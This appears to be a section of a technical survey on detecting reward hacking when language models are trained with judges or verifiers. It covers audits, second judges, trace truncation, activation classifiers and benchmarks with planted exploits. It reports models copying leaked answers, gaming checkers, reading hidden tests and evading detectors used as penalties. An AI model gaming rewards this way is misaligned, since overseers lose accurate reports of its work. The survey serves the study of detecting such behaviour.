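Suppose a judge accepts two answers to a medical question, "lower the dose" and "stop the drug", and rejects all others. During training, "lower the dose" rises from 20% to 70% of outputs, and "stop the drug" falls from 30% to 25%. The table shows three possible cases that differ only in which accepted answers are correct.

| What is correct | True accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
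|---|---|---|
| both answers | 50% → 95% | 0% → 0% |
| only "lower the dose" | 20% → 70% | 30% → 25% |
| only "stop the drug" | 30% → 25% | 20% → 70% |

All three worlds start with the same policy, judge and random numbers. The training program therefore draws the same prompt, samples the same output, gets the same verdict and makes the same update. The records match after one step and, by induction, after every later step. Logging gradients or probabilities doesn't help distinguish the worlds, because the program computes them from the same policy and verdicts.

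An alarm based on the record therefore goes off equally often in the world without exploits and in the other two, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate. Even a developer who knows that one of the answers is wrong can't work out which, because any guess fails in one of those two worlds. A rule based on the record also can't be guaranteed to reduce wrong answers without reducing correct ones. For example, making "stop the drug" rarer reduces exploits in one world and correct answers in another. The KL penalty and gradient regularisation have the same limitation because neither uses information about correctness.

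The proof assumes that the truth affects training only through the judge's verdicts, and that nothing else rules out any of the worlds. In effect, it treats the outputs as strings without meaning. But a doctor who reads them may know that stopping this drug is dangerous, and a language model may have learned this too. A detector can therefore succeed on a particular task, but only with knowledge from outside the record or an assumption about what exploits look like. The proof also assumes that the judge accepts every correct answer, but dropping that assumption only adds possible worlds.

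The researchers also simulated a small policy whose true accuracy they could compute. The reward rose in every run. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, accuracy also rose. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

### A verifier that checks two digits

One experiment measured how much outside information can recover, using Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, using a table in the prompt. The verifier checked only the last pair of the twelve-digit result. Each prompt also included a hint that ended in the correct pair but contained errors earlier, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mix of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject.

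They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with and without audits that revealed whether an accepted output was correct. The program used the audited outputs to estimate which parameter changes would make accepted errors more likely. It took the opposite changes as a correction, removed the part that would change the overall acceptance rate, and applied the rest to the policy. The table gives averages over five training runs.

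| Training | Audits per run | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| before GRPO | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO, a quarter of accepted outputs audited | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| GRPO, all accepted outputs audited | 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% |

Without audits, the policy learned to copy the hint almost every time, while its reward curve looked excellent. When the program audited a quarter of the accepted outputs, it gave each error it found four times the weight to account for errors in the outputs it had not checked. Leaving the acceptance rate out of the correction sped up early progress but did not improve the final result. A simpler version without that step ended at 96.1% with a quarter of the outputs audited and 98.4% with all of them audited.

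This was a favourable case for audits because the same exploit worked on every prompt, the model had already learned the correct method, the labels contained no errors, and every accepted output had some chance of being audited. Padding in legal opinions can take many forms, and experts sometimes disagree about it, so 72 labels might not be enough there. If a developer never audits a certain kind of question, an exploit confined to those questions can go unnoticed.

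### The size of an audit

A developer may only want to find out whether the policy has an exploit at all. Experts can check a random sample of its current outputs, ideally without seeing the rewards. If a share $e$ of the outputs are exploits, the probability that a sample of $n$ contains none is $(1-e)^n$. To notice an exploit rate of 5% with 95% confidence, the developer needs $0.95^n \le 0.05$, so

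$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

and 59 checked outputs are enough. The number changes a lot with the circumstances.

| Situation | Outputs to check |
|---|---|
| 5% of outputs are exploits | 59 |
| 1% of outputs are exploits | 299 |
| 5%, but experts recognise only 70% of them | 85 |
| 5%, and experts check only accepted outputs (60% of the total) | 35 |

The last row assumes that the judge accepts every exploit, which makes exploits more common among the accepted outputs.

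An audit can miss an exploit that is about to spread. In the earlier example of a lenient judge, a stock phrase initially appeared in 0.7% of outputs, and 59 checks would find it only about a third of the time. The developer therefore has to repeat the audit as training continues, and ten audits of this size take 590 checks.

The calculation also assumes that one case is enough to establish an exploit. This is reasonable for an empty phrase or a forged user request, which an honest attempt would not contain. But the initial policy sometimes hedges and pads, so for these habits the developer has to show that they have become more common. If the rate rises from 5% to 10%, the developer would need to check about 430 outputs from each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

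### A second judge

Judges from other model families cost much less than experts, and the three-judge panel described earlier used them in this way. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a single stronger judge from another family, which grades the policy's answers every 20 steps on questions unlike those in training. The method checks whether this judge's score curve diverges from the training judge's, because a constant bias in either judge doesn't affect whether the curves diverge. A weakness that both judges share still goes unnoticed, as with the invented refusals.

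A single judge's count of exploits is unreliable. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), four judges looked for exploits in the same 2,272 runs of software agents, and one labelled many more runs suspicious than the others did. The judges agreed more on how to rank the runs by suspiciousness than on how to classify each one. Developers might therefore make better use of these judges by having experts check the outputs that several of them rank as most suspicious.

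Judges may also need to see how the policy produced its result. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and uses a Claude model and a GPT model to judge whether the agent took them. In its "no-signal" task, the two judges agreed on 41 cases of exploitation. In all 41, they relied on the steps the agent had taken because the final code did not directly show the exploit.

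### How early the reward is available

Reading the trace doesn't help if the policy never mentions the exploit there. Instead, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) measure how much of its trace a policy needs to earn the reward in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*. Their method, TRACE, assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less reasoning than solving the problem. It cuts the trace at several points, makes the policy answer immediately at each one, and averages the proxy reward over a few sampled answers. The score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the trace kept.

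An honest policy might earn average rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its trace, which gives an area under the reward curve of 0.34. A policy that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.2, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, which gives 0.88. TRACE flags an output if its score exceeds the initial policy's average. Unlike the tests of detachment, it measures whether a truncated trace can already earn the reward, even if the answer changes from one cut to the next.

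Wang and colleagues planted two loopholes in mathematics problems and two in programming tasks. In some mathematics runs, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In others, the checker accepted any negative number, and the policy learned to reason normally and then add a minus sign. In the programming tasks, either the prompt contained a solution or the checker accepted any program containing the word "else". They could identify the exploits by closing the loophole, or by changing the leaked answer, and seeing whether the policy then failed.

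The table shows F1 scores for detecting exploits by policies trained with a leaked answer or solution in every prompt.

| Task | TRACE | Language model reading the trace |
|---|---|---|
| mathematics | near 1.0 | about 0.7 |
| programming | 0.6 | below 0.1 |

TRACE still scored above 0.8 in mathematics when only about a quarter of the training problems leaked their answers. Sorting outputs by their TRACE scores also helped a language model find the disguised answers without being told about them.

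TRACE would be easy to compute for a probability reward, because the reward after each cut is the probability of the reference answer given the shortened trace. With a judge, each cut requires generating and judging new answers. The bigger difficulty is that policies can also earn the reward early without exploiting it. The image-quality models described earlier rated images just as well with filler in place of their traces, so TRACE might well have flagged them. It might also flag good long answers, which may need hardly any trace.

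According to Wang and colleagues, the method doesn't suit tasks that a model can solve without written reasoning, and it gives an inflated score to a policy that keeps writing after it has found the answer. They suggest measuring that inflation on questions known to have no loophole. The threshold also becomes less sensitive if the initial policy already exploits the reward. One of their policies stopped writing traces altogether, so the method had no trace to cut.

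### Classifiers on internal activations

A detector can also use the policy's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it generates text. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions each of a Falcon, a Llama and a Qwen model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on answers that game a scoring rule. They passed the activations of both versions through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as features of which only a few are active at once. For each monitored layer, they then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the two versions using these features. The detector averages the resulting probabilities over tokens and layers and flags an output if the average is at least 0.5.

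The researchers tested the detector on model versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data, with 5% to 90% gaming examples, and obtained F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.95. But GPT-4o supplied the labels, so these scores measure agreement with another judge. The models had also learned from written examples how to game scores, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning finds its own exploits. And because the two kinds of training data differ in other ways, the classifier may partly recognise their style. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for text-based detectors, guards against this problem by training a detector on all but one source of examples and testing it on the remaining source.

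Another approach is to look for what the policy represents as true. The classifier that Bottman and Oblomkov applied to bluffing models did this, but fitting it required puzzles with known answers. In medicine, experts would have to supply those answers. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures both a model's internal assessment of whether a solution is correct and its prediction of whether that solution will earn the reward. It repeats both measurements on the same solutions at successive checkpoints, so any change must come from the model. If a policy came to predict rewards for work it represents as wrong, that would be good evidence of exploitation.

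These detectors only observe the policy. If a developer also uses one to penalise outputs, the policy can learn to evade it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that when a detector is used this way, its accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it works.

### Planted exploits

Developers can detect exploitation without judging outputs by planting an exploit whose use a program can record. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave agents text-based games and a simulated file system. Depending on the game, the file system contained the solution, game code with a bug, the opponent's instructions, or a file that the opponent read every turn. A program recorded whenever an agent used one of these.

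Exploitation rates varied widely between exploits. Averaged over twelve models, agents exploited the bug in 34.8% of runs but edited the opponent's input in only 3.8%. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of runs, so a model that passes one such test may fail another.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 practical computing tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They put each task's solution and tests in a folder with a notice describing its contents, and logged every access to the folder. They then varied what the prompt said about the folder.

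| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| none | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| avoid any vulnerability that allows an unintended solution | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| do not read the folder | 0% | 16.3% |

Every recorded access is real, but the method misses any exploit the researchers did not plant, so these rates are lower bounds. Some accesses also need interpretation. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user it had done so, and offered to redo the task without them.

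Both studies tested finished models, and neither used rewards from expert answers. A developer could adapt the idea by swapping the reference answers among a set of held-out questions. An honest answer should then earn little reward, because the reference answers a different question. If the policy's reward against these mismatched references rises during training, the policy has learned something that scores well regardless of the question, such as an empty phrase. Planting an exploit in the training prompts risks teaching it to the policy, but this test avoids that risk because its questions are kept out of training. Neither study tried this test, and it would not detect a policy that copies the expert's phrasing for each question.

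### Warning signs

Output length, divergence from the initial policy and the variety of outputs are warning signs that are easy to monitor because they are already in the training record. None of them can prove exploitation, and in the runs described so far they were sometimes useful and sometimes misleading.

| Sign | Where it accompanied an exploit | Where it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| sudden change in length | outputs shrank to "Thought Process:" | proof traces shrank while predictions of the proofs improved |
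| surge in divergence | the same "Thought Process:" run | a policy can also diverge by learning to solve the task |
| loss of variety | nearly all abstracts were about microplastics in oysters | correct short answers also become more alike |
| reward rises while held-out ratings stall | lists replaced rules in the train puzzles | invented refusals raised the ratings too |

Wang and colleagues compared some of these signs in two runs, one with leaked answers and one without. Trace length and KL divergence changed in similar ways in both runs, while the TRACE score rose only in the run with the leak. Monitoring length would also have missed the padded explanations of access rules described earlier.

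A gap between reward and held-out ratings is a stronger sign of exploitation, because the ratings bring in outside information. But the gap could also appear without exploitation, either because the ratings are close to the top of their scale or because the held-out questions require something that training doesn't teach.

To measure how reliable a detector is, researchers need runs in which they know when exploitation began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides six such runs, made by planting biases in judges. The detectors see the outputs and other observable training data but not the bonuses those biases add. The start of exploitation can be hard to date even with full knowledge of the reward, and for one run the study gives a range from step 301 to step 443.

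The value of an alarm also depends on how common exploits are. Suppose one run in ten develops an exploit, and an alarm goes off in 80% of those runs and 20% of the others. Out of 100 runs, it goes off in 8 with an exploit and 18 without, so an alarm is right 31% of the time. That is too low to justify discarding a run, but high enough to justify having experts check 59 outputs from the latest checkpoint.
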